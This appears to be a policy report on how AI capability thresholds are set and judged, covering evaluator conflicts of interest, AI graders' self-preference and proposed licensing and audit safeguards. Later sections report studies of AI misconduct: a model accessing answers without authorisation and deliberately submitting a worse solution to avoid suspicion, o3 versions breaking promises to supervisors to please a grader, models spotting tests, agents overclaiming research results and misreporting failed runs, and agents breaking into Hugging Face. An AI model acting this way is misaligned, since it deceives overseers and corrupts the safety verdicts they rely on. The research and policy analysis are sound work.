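Anthropic also acted on its doubts about automated research. Opus 4.6 already had the ASL-3 security that crossing the threshold would have required, and the company still wrote its sabotage report, which METR reviewed in March. The disputed survey therefore made little difference to how Anthropic protected the model.

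Doubt had less effect on the higher threshold for biological weapons, which concerned help to state weapons programmes and would have required ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic admitted "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about whether Opus 4.6 was below it, but kept the model at ASL-3. Its best evidence was the virology trial, in which experts using the model made 6.6 critical errors per plan. Fewer errors would suggest a more dangerous model, and the warning level was 1.8, down from 4.5 in earlier rounds. Experts using Opus 4.5 had made only 5.6 errors, but they had four days and the Opus 4.6 group had three, so the newer model may look safer than it was.

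Anthropic acted on its doubts in the two cases where it had safeguards ready or could write a report, but not in the case that called for expensive new safeguards. Three cases are too few to show that cost determined these decisions, and the expert red-teamers did find Opus 4.6 poor at producing new ideas in biology. But a rule that requires caution when in doubt is hardest to follow when the safeguards cost the most. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought the release was correct but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might misjudge the next major model.

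### Verdicts in late 2026

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for help with novel ones. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. On automated research, METR was more inclined than Anthropic to think that the company's models had crossed the redefined threshold, though Anthropic reached the same verdict in November.

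OpenAI's leadership makes the equivalent decisions after hearing from its internal Safety Advisory Group. As a precaution, the company also applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks online, in July 2025 without definitive evidence that the system needed them. In September 2026 it went further and concluded that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that forces it to slow down, so a verdict that a model has crossed a threshold usually deserves more trust than a verdict that it hasn't, unless the company gains from advertising how powerful its model is.

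### What outside evaluators have at stake

An outside evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to see anything the public can't. METR, one such evaluator, needs future access from the same few companies it evaluates, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its June 2026 progress report, for example, lists a review of Anthropic's risk assessment and a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

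The terms of publication can matter as much as access. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto the whole document, but it did neither. An unused veto can still make a reviewer more careful about what to write, and METR showed Anthropic a list of its disagreements and then a draft before publication. But Anthropic let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR has said it wants to limit companies to removing sensitive information in future.

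A later METR project had better terms. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape control. The companies approved which confidential evidence METR could publish but, according to METR, had no editorial control. METR also depended less on the goodwill of any one company because four took part.

Payment puts a different pressure on evaluators. METR has said that it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Commercial firms work for clients and may want to be hired again. One such firm, the consultancy Deloitte, graded the 2025 bioweapons trial and designed the later virology one. The 2025 trial still helped lead Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards, so commercial graders don't always produce the result their client would prefer.

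Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know how a lab might go wrong because they have worked in one, but they may also share its assumptions or be judging their friends' work. A tester who hopes for a job at a lab has a more direct reason to be lenient.

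Evaluators can also be biased towards finding danger. Alarming results attract attention, and donors are more likely to fund an organisation that studies catastrophic risk if the risk seems real. Many people also choose this work because they are already worried. An evaluator with this bias would interpret vague thresholds as low and treat missing evidence as a sign of danger.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 evidence doesn't fit well with a bias toward either pleasing Anthropic or finding danger, because METR criticized the survey but readily agreed that the risk was very low. METR did rely partly on its own tests, and it had a stake in that part of its reasoning because its reputation depends on people trusting them. Because METR published its reasons, readers can accept its criticism of the survey without trusting those tests.

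Outsiders can also review only what someone asks or allows them to. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not.

### Government testers

Governments have knowledge that companies and charities lack. Anthropic says it doesn't fully understand who might build a biological weapon or what help they would need, partly because information is restricted. For nuclear weapons, it relies on the US Department of Energy, whose experts test its models and share only general results and guidance. Neither side publishes the findings, so the public has to trust both.

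The American and British government institutes tested Claude Opus 4 together before its release and were due to receive a nearly complete copy of Anthropic's internal capabilities report. For Opus 4.6, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week for its biology tests. A week may be enough to find an obvious danger, but it is a short time to learn how to bring out a new model's full capabilities.

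Government testers don't need a developer's fees, but the governments that employ them have their own interests. A government may want its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, which favours a lenient verdict. It may also be a developer's customer. Anthropic, for example, makes a version of Claude for the US government. A government in dispute with a company could instead want a harsh verdict to use against it. In all these cases, officials can keep their results secret, which makes a biased verdict from government testers harder to detect than one from METR.

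Anthropic has given the American and British institutes access to its models voluntarily, so they also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The EU's AI Office can demand access, so it is free of that pressure, though it still faces political pressure.

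## What changes when AI systems help to set or apply the tests?

AI models now help test AI models. Evaluators often use a language model to grade thousands of answers because human graders would be too slow and expensive. Models also prepare test material and run experiments. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models played doctors in 1,600 simulated consultations, and a ninth played the patients. The eight models then graded the consultations, including their own.

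An AI grader can be biased even though it has no financial or career interest in the developer. It may favour text that resembles its own. If the tested company supplies the grader, the company's choices may affect the grader's verdicts. Training might also lead a model to act as if it had a stake in the result.

A model that helps run tests can also simply make a mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same mistake would make a model look safer than it is.

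### Claude's rating of its own share of research

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also measures how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute.

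No duty depends on the 26% figure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns how fast AI progresses, not who leads the work. But a law or policy could easily use such a figure as a proxy for automation. The developer's own model would then be measuring how much of its research the developer had automated.

The share of projects that a model leads depends heavily on what counts as leading. Suppose a company has 100 equally large projects. Its model plans and carries out 26 of them, and in another 30 a person chooses the question and the model does everything else. The model's share is 26% if leading requires choosing the question, and 56% if it doesn't. Either definition is reasonable, so a company could choose the one that kept it under a cutoff.

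The rise since February is harder to attribute to a biased grader than the 26% itself is. If the grader added the same number of points to Claude's share in both months, the February figure shows that it added less than one. But a grader might instead give Claude too much credit whenever Claude takes part in a project. The estimate would then rise if Claude took part in many more projects in August, even if people still led most of them. The comparison also requires the same grader and instructions in both months, because a newer model might rate the same work differently.

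### Do graders favour their own text?

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recounts that a 2024 study of three models by Panickssery and colleagues linked a model's preference for its own summaries to its ability to recognise them. Later studies of ten models found no consistent ability to do this. Another explanation for the preference is that models acting as judges tend to give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text usually is.

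A model that ranks its own answer first may be right, so researchers have to separate bias from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge model's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgment that stands in for the answer's true quality. According to Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the measured bias by a third to a half. Style therefore seems to explain a good part, but not all, of the preference.

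A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, in which case it might pick another model's wrong answer just as easily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing against models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on average, although one large model, Qwen2.5-72B, still had a preference of 20%, down from 54%. On a multiple-choice exam, seven of the 11 models still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

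Self-preference also varies between models. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, five of the 11 models had either no preference for their own answers to the mathematics problems or a slight preference against them, after the correction. Subtracting a standard amount from every score therefore can't correct for self-preference.

Ansari and colleagues found a much more uniform bias in recent models. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Because all eight models ranked the same answers, a model would not appear biased for ranking its own answers highly if the others ranked them just as highly.

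On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight did this, including some whose answers were among the weakest. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and it shrank by only 0.09 positions when they revealed which model wrote each answer. In the simulated consultations it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. These figures compare AI judges with one another, not with doctors, so they don't show which ranking was medically right.

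Żatuchin's own results suggest otherwise. He reanalysed an experiment in which five older models, including GPT-4, chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal and the model's general preferences would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true difference is unlikely to be above about four points, but the data can't rule out a smaller one.

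The same experiment found a far larger preference that all the models shared. They chose product descriptions written by GPT-4 over human ones 77 to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. Using another company's model as the grader would therefore do little to correct a bias against human work. Żatuchin's study and Ansari's are compatible, because one mostly measured choices between human and AI text, while the other measured choices among AI texts.

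An AI grader's preference for AI text matters most when a threshold compares a model with people, as Anthropic's old threshold for automated research did. Epoch AI found a similar bias in November 2026, when six recent models preferred their own output to better human work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that Epoch graded the models by hand on tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees on any task. If Epoch had let the models do the grading, it might have concluded that they were ready to replace its staff.

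### When a few points change the verdict

Self-preference can also work against the developer. On a test of dangerous abilities, a grader that overrates its own model's answers makes the model look more dangerous and so more likely to cross the threshold. AI agents may similarly overstate their results in automated research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique that matched one human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A company that believed such claims might declare a threshold met too early.

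The same lenient grading helps the developer on a test of safeguards, where a good score means that the model behaved well. Suppose a company may release a model if at most 10% of its answers to 1,000 harmful requests are unacceptable. The model actually gives unacceptable answers 12% of the time, but a grader from the same model family marks a quarter of those answers as acceptable. The reported rate is then about 9%, and the model will probably pass.

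The table gives the chance that each of several models passes with an accurate grader and with one that reports a rate three percentage points too low. These figures account for random variation in which requests the test includes.

| True rate of unacceptable answers | Chance of passing with an accurate grader | Chance of passing with the lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 11% | 17% | 99% |
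| 12% | 3% | 88% |
| 13% | Under 1% | About 50% |
| 16% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The lenient grader makes almost no difference to the models at 8% and 16%, but it reverses the likely verdict on the models at 11% and 12%. A longer test wouldn't help, because a larger sample reduces chance errors but leaves the bias unchanged. With 10,000 requests, the accurate grader would almost always fail the model at 12%, and the lenient one would almost always pass it.

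A bias of this size can be harmless in a ranking. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found signs that individual judges favoured models from their own family, but correcting for this hardly changed the order of the models. One reason may be that a panel dilutes each judge's bias. If Ansari and colleagues had averaged the ranks from all eight judges, a model's bias toward its own answer would have moved that answer by only about 0.15 positions (1.22 ÷ 8), and every other model would have received a similar boost.

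A threshold offers less protection against biased judges than a ranking does, because the verdict depends on a model's absolute score, not its rank. If every judge on a panel is three points too lenient, the ranking stays the same, but a model just over the limit on unacceptable answers may pass. So if a developer reports that bias didn't affect its ranking of models, bias may still have affected whether its own model met the cutoff.

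Graders have other faults that a developer could exploit. In the experiment Żatuchin reanalysed, the order of the two descriptions decided about 40% of the choices in a typical run. The experimenters showed each pair in both orders, so this didn't systematically favour one author, but a careless tester might use only one order. Ansari and colleagues also cite a study in which long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. A developer could therefore raise its model's safety score by training it to write longer answers.

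### Graders supplied by the tested company

A company that supplies the AI grader chooses its model, its instructions and the examples of good and bad answers it is shown. Each choice can change the results, so the company can bend a threshold this way just as it can by choosing the test. For example, a grader told to count an answer as dangerous only if it contains every step of a method will mark fewer answers as dangerous than one told to also count answers missing one easily found step, even if both follow their instructions perfectly.

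AI companies train their models to have a certain character, such as cautious or agreeable, and this can also affect how the models grade. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, gave identical stories to graders trained to have different characters and found that a grader's character shifted its scores. The graders only slightly favoured stories written by models that shared their character or model family. A company could therefore get a lenient grader as a side effect of making its model pleasant to use, and a test that checks only for self-preference could miss this.

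Garg's experiment gives outsiders a reason to ask which version of a model did the grading, since two versions might score the same answers differently. But the experiment concerned stories, so it doesn't show how much a model's character would affect its verdict on a biological weapons test. It also doesn't show that any company has tuned a grader to get a lenient result.

One company's choices can affect tests well beyond its own. According to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking. If those models gave higher scores to a certain style of answer, that bias would carry into many benchmarks that OpenAI had no part in designing. OpenAI could gain an advantage this way without lobbying anyone, and might not know that it had one.

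Outsiders can check a company's grader only if they can see what it graded, which is difficult when the material is confidential research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

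That reason is plausible, since details of how AI speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. Readers have even less basis for checking a model's ratings of thousands of internal tasks. Anthropic plans to have its embedded outside evaluators monitor these measurements. The evaluators could have a different model rate the same tasks.

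### Could a model have a stake in the result?

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often determines which behaviour is rewarded. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but it may instead learn to give whatever answer it expects the grader to reward. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards the right things.

To separate them, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their grader (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents written by another language model. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other's swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could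 be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

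The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Since both copies started from the same model and faced the same tasks, the documents must have caused the difference. The researchers also tried the method on separate models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, so they knew the right answer in advance, and the method gave it.

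These versions of o3 came from a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also warn that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested. But they found the same upward trend across 14 coding evaluations, even for trivial style choices such as which quotation marks to use.

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour harder to measure. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test, and wrote the code the user preferred. An evaluator who saw only the code would have concluded that the model was siding with the user. The researchers chose this example by hand, so it shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

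In another case they cite, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was apparently trying to hide its cheating rather than stay below a threshold, but it still scored lower than it could have. A model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities could lead a company to the wrong verdict.

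The models in the o3 experiment were being graded on tasks rather than grading other models, and nothing suggests that they had any preference about where a legal or company threshold lay. Neither this experiment nor the studies of self-preference document an AI system moving such a threshold in its own favour, but none of them was designed to look for that.

A model could bias a verdict without any wish to avoid regulation. Suppose a company trains a grader by rewarding it whenever it agrees with the company's staff. If the staff tend to excuse borderline answers, a grader that seeks reward will learn to excuse them too. It may keep doing so even when given written instructions to be strict, just as the late version of o3 broke promises when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task.

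Researchers could test this by adapting the o3 experiment. They would train one copy of a grader on documents saying that its training rewarded lenient verdicts, and another on documents saying that it rewarded strict ones. Both copies would then grade the same answers under the same instructions. If their verdicts differed, the grader would be responding partly to what it expected to be rewarded for, and not only to the answers.

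## Which arrangements make a threshold harder to bend?

A company can bend a threshold most easily when it knows its own model's score and also controls the cutoff, the test or the verdict. Most proposed safeguards prevent a company from having both that knowledge and that control, or help outsiders notice when it does. Each safeguard has a drawback and gives power to someone else, who may have interests too.

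### Separating the cutoff, the test and the verdict

A threshold is harder to bend when one body sets the cutoff, another tests the model and a third decides whether the model has crossed it. The body that sets the cutoff can't place it just above a model's private score, because it doesn't know the score. But a failure by one body can still let a dangerous model through. If the testers use a weak test, the third body, even if honest, will clear the model on their evidence. It therefore needs the power to reject a test as too weak and order a better one.

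Experts broadly favour dividing the work. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited, in autumn 2024. Of those invited, 268 belonged to an AI expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 were AI researchers outside that network. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

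| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether models exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| State bodies should check whether models exceed thresholds | 0.89 |
| AI companies should check whether models exceed thresholds | 0.79 |
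| Governments and AI companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Private-sector participants were less keen on outside scrutiny than the others. They gave 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from everyone else. They also tended to disagree that compute thresholds should single out models for further scrutiny, while the others tended to agree. Self-interest could explain this, but people who work in industry may also know more about the faults of compute as a proxy.

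The survey measured opinion, so it can't show that panels set better thresholds. Companies can also dominate a panel because they can pay specialists to attend every meeting, while campaign groups often can't.

### Who picks and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund removes that reason. Among pollution auditors in Gujarat, these two changes, together with repeat measurements and bonuses for accuracy, cut false reports by about 80%. The evidence for the other safeguards on this list is weaker.

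*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for outside checks on AI developers. Auditors would see confidential information and examine the whole company, including its security and the models only its staff can use. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically out of reach for now. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in demand for audits.

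Brundage and colleagues think it isn't enough to ban payment that depends on an audit's result. They also think auditors could be paid by insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy, rather than by the companies they audit. They don't recommend any of these options yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

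The laws passed in 2026 still let developers pay those who assess them. Illinois requires each large developer to retain its own auditor, and California's new law on evaluators lets them take money from the company they assess. But in Illinois, the state agency can divide the cost of administering the act among large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The legislature could create a common fund by extending that levy to cover the audits.

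A common fund also addresses the problem of having few clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of their fees. If only five to eight companies need audits, a specialist evaluator would struggle to stay under either limit. With five equally large clients, it would get 20% of its fees from each, and with eight it would get 12.5%.

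The cost of an outside investigation looks manageable. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). That is 0.08% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. OpenAI donated the credits, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A common fund could have paid for the computing, but METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the evidence.

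Whoever runs the fund could weaken it by setting fees too low for careful work or by admitting lenient firms to the lottery. Industries also resist giving up the choice of who evaluates them. Issuers of complex securities had been choosing their own credit-rating agencies, and in 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead. The final law left the decision to regulators after a study, and they never adopted the idea.

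### Licensing evaluators

Licensing auditors stops a developer from hiring one that is unqualified or that certifies itself. The FRONTIER Act would require federal licences. California has begun to build a state scheme through two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters's summary of the bill. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law for the state.

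The other California law, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the agency decide when to suspend an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. But the law doesn't require any developer to have an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit only counts as relevant evidence, not conclusive evidence.

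An early version of SB 813 shows how a licensing scheme could serve developers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), it would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over models that a designated private body had certified, and so a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. The final law contains no such immunity.

Days before the final vote, the legislature also cut from the bill a planned state commission and the state's task of developing safety standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed those amendments but still opposed the bill. It objected that California was licensing auditors before deciding which AI systems needed an audit or what an audit should examine. It also pointed out that applicants need no minimum experience or independent validation of their methods,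 so state approval could make a weak firm look credible.

These are good objections, but they are hard to reconcile with the group's approval of the amendments, since state standards could have answered some of them. The group prefers that companies run their own risk management and impact assessments, which would leave the measuring to developers. It also wants California to rely on international standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) notes that the main international standards body reviews its standards every five years, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

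Even a well-designed licence gives power to the people who write its conditions. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may stop one another from writing criteria that favour a single firm, but they share an interest in cheap, lenient audits. Established evaluators would benefit from conditions so demanding that no new evaluator can qualify.

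Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, and withdraw the first auditor's licence if the work was poor. The financial board has had its own failures. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the people involved had moved to KPMG from the board.

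### Fixing the test before anyone knows the result

A company that has to state its cutoff, tasks and method of analysis in advance can't decide afterwards that a 25% improvement isn't "significant". Scientists call this pre-registration. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large, publicly funded American trials of heart disease treatments. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. New treatments may also have become harder to find, but the drop is large enough to suggest that researchers had been choosing favourable outcomes.

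Pre-registration doesn't prevent a company from running private trials before it registers. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring companies to register the cutoff before training starts and letting the evaluator hold the tasks. A fixed plan can be too rigid, since testers may discover a danger that nobody had listed. They should be free to add tests, as long as an added test can't cancel a bad result on the registered one.

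Weak testing is another way to bend a threshold, and publishing the elicitation methods and raw results exposes it. Readers need to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it used and how it scored on each task. But a published biology test can help an attacker, and developers can train their models to pass any test they have seen. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive tests private while giving other auditors enough detail to repeat the work. Companies would promise not to train on the tests, and evaluators could add marked text to them that would reveal whether a model had learned from them. A developer could still hide embarrassing results by calling them sensitive, so an arbitrator should settle disputes over redactions.

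Neither safeguard helps if the test measures the wrong thing. *Griggs* put the burden on employers to show that a test related to the job. A similar duty could require AI evaluators to show that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and that the result holds outside the test. For a virology quiz, they could run laboratory trials with harmless materials and check whether models with higher quiz scores gave novices more help. If those models didn't, the quiz would be a poor basis for a threshold.

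Such a trial takes months, and many tests would fail it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A developer could exploit that difficulty by challenging every test that shows danger. The duty should therefore fall on whoever relies on a test, including a developer that uses one to show its model is safe.

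The scope of the test also matters. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

### Controlling later changes

A fixed review date stops a company from keeping an outdated threshold off the agenda, and a stated rule for revision limits the changes it can ask for at the review. For example, a law could set the compute cutoff each January at a tenth of the largest known training run. Nobody could then time a change to suit a product. But the cutoff would keep rising as training runs grew, even if better algorithms were making smaller models dangerous. A safer rule would also require evidence about what the newly exempt models can do.

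Audit results also need to expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse when the company changes the model or its safeguards enough to undermine the finding. They acknowledge that experts haven't agreed on how large that change must be.

Advance approval is the strongest protection against weakening a rule just before a release. Under the Voting Rights Act, covered states had to get approval before changing their voting rules. Illinois only requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, so the change can take effect before outsiders have read it. Under an approval rule, Anthropic would have had to defend its wider exclusion of insiders before it released Claude Opus 4.

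An approval rule might also discourage companies from adopting strict policies, because they couldn't easily undo them. The rule could let companies try a stricter policy for six months, after which the policy would lapse unless they renewed it. Deciding what counts as weakening a policy is harder. When a company replaces one test with another, even experts may not know which is stricter, and a reviewer who wants to help the company can call the change neutral. The simplest answer is to require approval for every change to a test or cutoff in the three months before a release.

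### Appeals and public input

If only developers can appeal, appeals make verdicts more lenient over time. Suppose a regulator makes 20 mistakes, ten too strict and ten too lenient, and appeals correct half the mistakes they address. Developers will appeal against the strict ones, which leaves five strict mistakes and ten lenient ones. If outsiders can challenge the lenient ones equally well, five of each remain.

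Outsiders rarely have the evidence to do as well. Researchers who test a model for dangers also risk losing their accounts or being sued, so Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for those who test in good faith. If anyone can appeal, companies might do so just to delay a competitor's release. An appeals body could limit this by requiring new evidence and rejecting weak cases within two weeks.

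Public input can help settle how much risk people should have to accept, which no test can determine. A designer can hide that judgement inside a technical cutoff. The experts in the Oxford survey rated public input only 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from academics, and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge. But people can say whether a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is acceptable without understanding a virology exam. Experts could then work out which test score corresponds to that risk.

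An open consultation is a poor way to find out what the public thinks. Schuett and colleagues ran one alongside their expert survey and got 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. A panel of citizens chosen by lottery would be more representative, although whoever wrote its briefing papers could still influence its conclusions.

### Redesigning the threshold for automated AI research

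Anthropic has defined its own threshold for automated research, measured its progress towards it, judged the result and revised the definition. The table shows how a law covering every large developer could divide these tasks.

| Part of the threshold | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Level of risk people will accept | Citizens' panel |
| Duties above the cutoff | Legislature |
| What to measure, and how | Technical standards body |
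| Cutoff | Expert panel that sees no company's results |
| Choice and payment of the evaluator | Common fund, by lottery among licensed firms |
| Running the test | The evaluator |
| Verdict | Government AI agency |
| Appeals from developers and outsiders | Specialist tribunal |
| Approval of later changes | Review commission |

The developer would supply access, data and objections, but it wouldn't control any part.

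The standards body might choose to measure how much faster a company's research goes with its newest model. The evaluator would draw 80 projects at random from the company's records instead of surveying staff. Staff would use the newest model on half of the projects and a fixed older model on the rest, and the evaluator would compare how long the two halves took. This would detect a large speed-up even if people still chose the direction of the research.

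Suppose the expert panel has set the cutoff at twice the speed, and the law requires safeguards unless the whole margin of error is below it. The evaluator finds that work goes 1.7 times as fast, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 2.2. The safeguards apply because the top of that range is above the cutoff, even though the best estimate is below it. The developer can ask for a larger test. With 320 projects, the range would shrink to about 1.5 to 1.9 if the estimate stayed the same, and the safeguards would no longer be required. Under this rule, a developer that believes its model is below the cutoff benefits from better evidence.

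A frontier developer could manage the delay from either test. If a project takes one week with the newest model, it takes 1.7 weeks with the old one, so the 40 slower projects in the smaller test would add 28 project-weeks in total. The larger test would add 112.

The measure has weaknesses. Staff know which model they are using and might not work as hard with the old one. Faster projects may not speed up research overall if everyone is waiting for computer chips. The comparison also leaves out projects that nobody would have tried without the newest model. The standards body would have to check the measure against the company's actual rate of progress.

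### Scarce experts, secrets and delay

There may be too few specialists to keep nine bodies separate in practice. Brundage and colleagues estimate that just a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If six of the nine bodies each needed ten specialists, they would take 60 people from the same small group that companies recruit from. Members would know one another, move between the bodies and share assumptions, so the other bodies could easily miss an error made by one.

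Strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the group further, because many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company, while other team members need only disclose theirs. They also suggest training academics as auditors. A small country could combine the bodies that set the cutoff and choose the measure, since neither would know any company's score. Combining the evaluator with the agency that gives the verdict would be riskier, because the agency would be judging its own test.

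Secrecy is a harder problem for automated research than for most other dangers. The evaluator would see which methods speed up a company's work, and a leak could help every competitor move faster, including the least careful. Each additional body with access gives spies another target. The evaluator could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises and pass only the measurements to the agency, but then everyone else would have to trust a few people whose work they couldn't check.

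The verdict could also come too late to be useful. If the test takes four weeks, the verdict two and an appeal three, the process lasts 63 days, well over half the usual gap between Anthropic's major releases in early 2025. Companies also use new models internally before release, so a verdict on automated research might arrive after the model had helped to build its successor. Applying the safeguards until the verdict would prevent that, but it would burden every developer, including those whose models turn out to be harmless. Developers in countries without such a law wouldn't have to wait.

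### Governments with interests of their own

Taking decisions away from companies usually means giving some of them to the state. A company that bends a threshold endangers people through its own models, but a government that can block models has power over the whole industry. It could hold up a model because the developer had refused a military contract or criticised the president, or because officials disliked the model's answers. It could then call the delay a safety decision and keep the evidence secret. This isn't a remote possibility, since both critics and defenders of Anthropic have described the US government's treatment of the company in 2026 as arbitrary.

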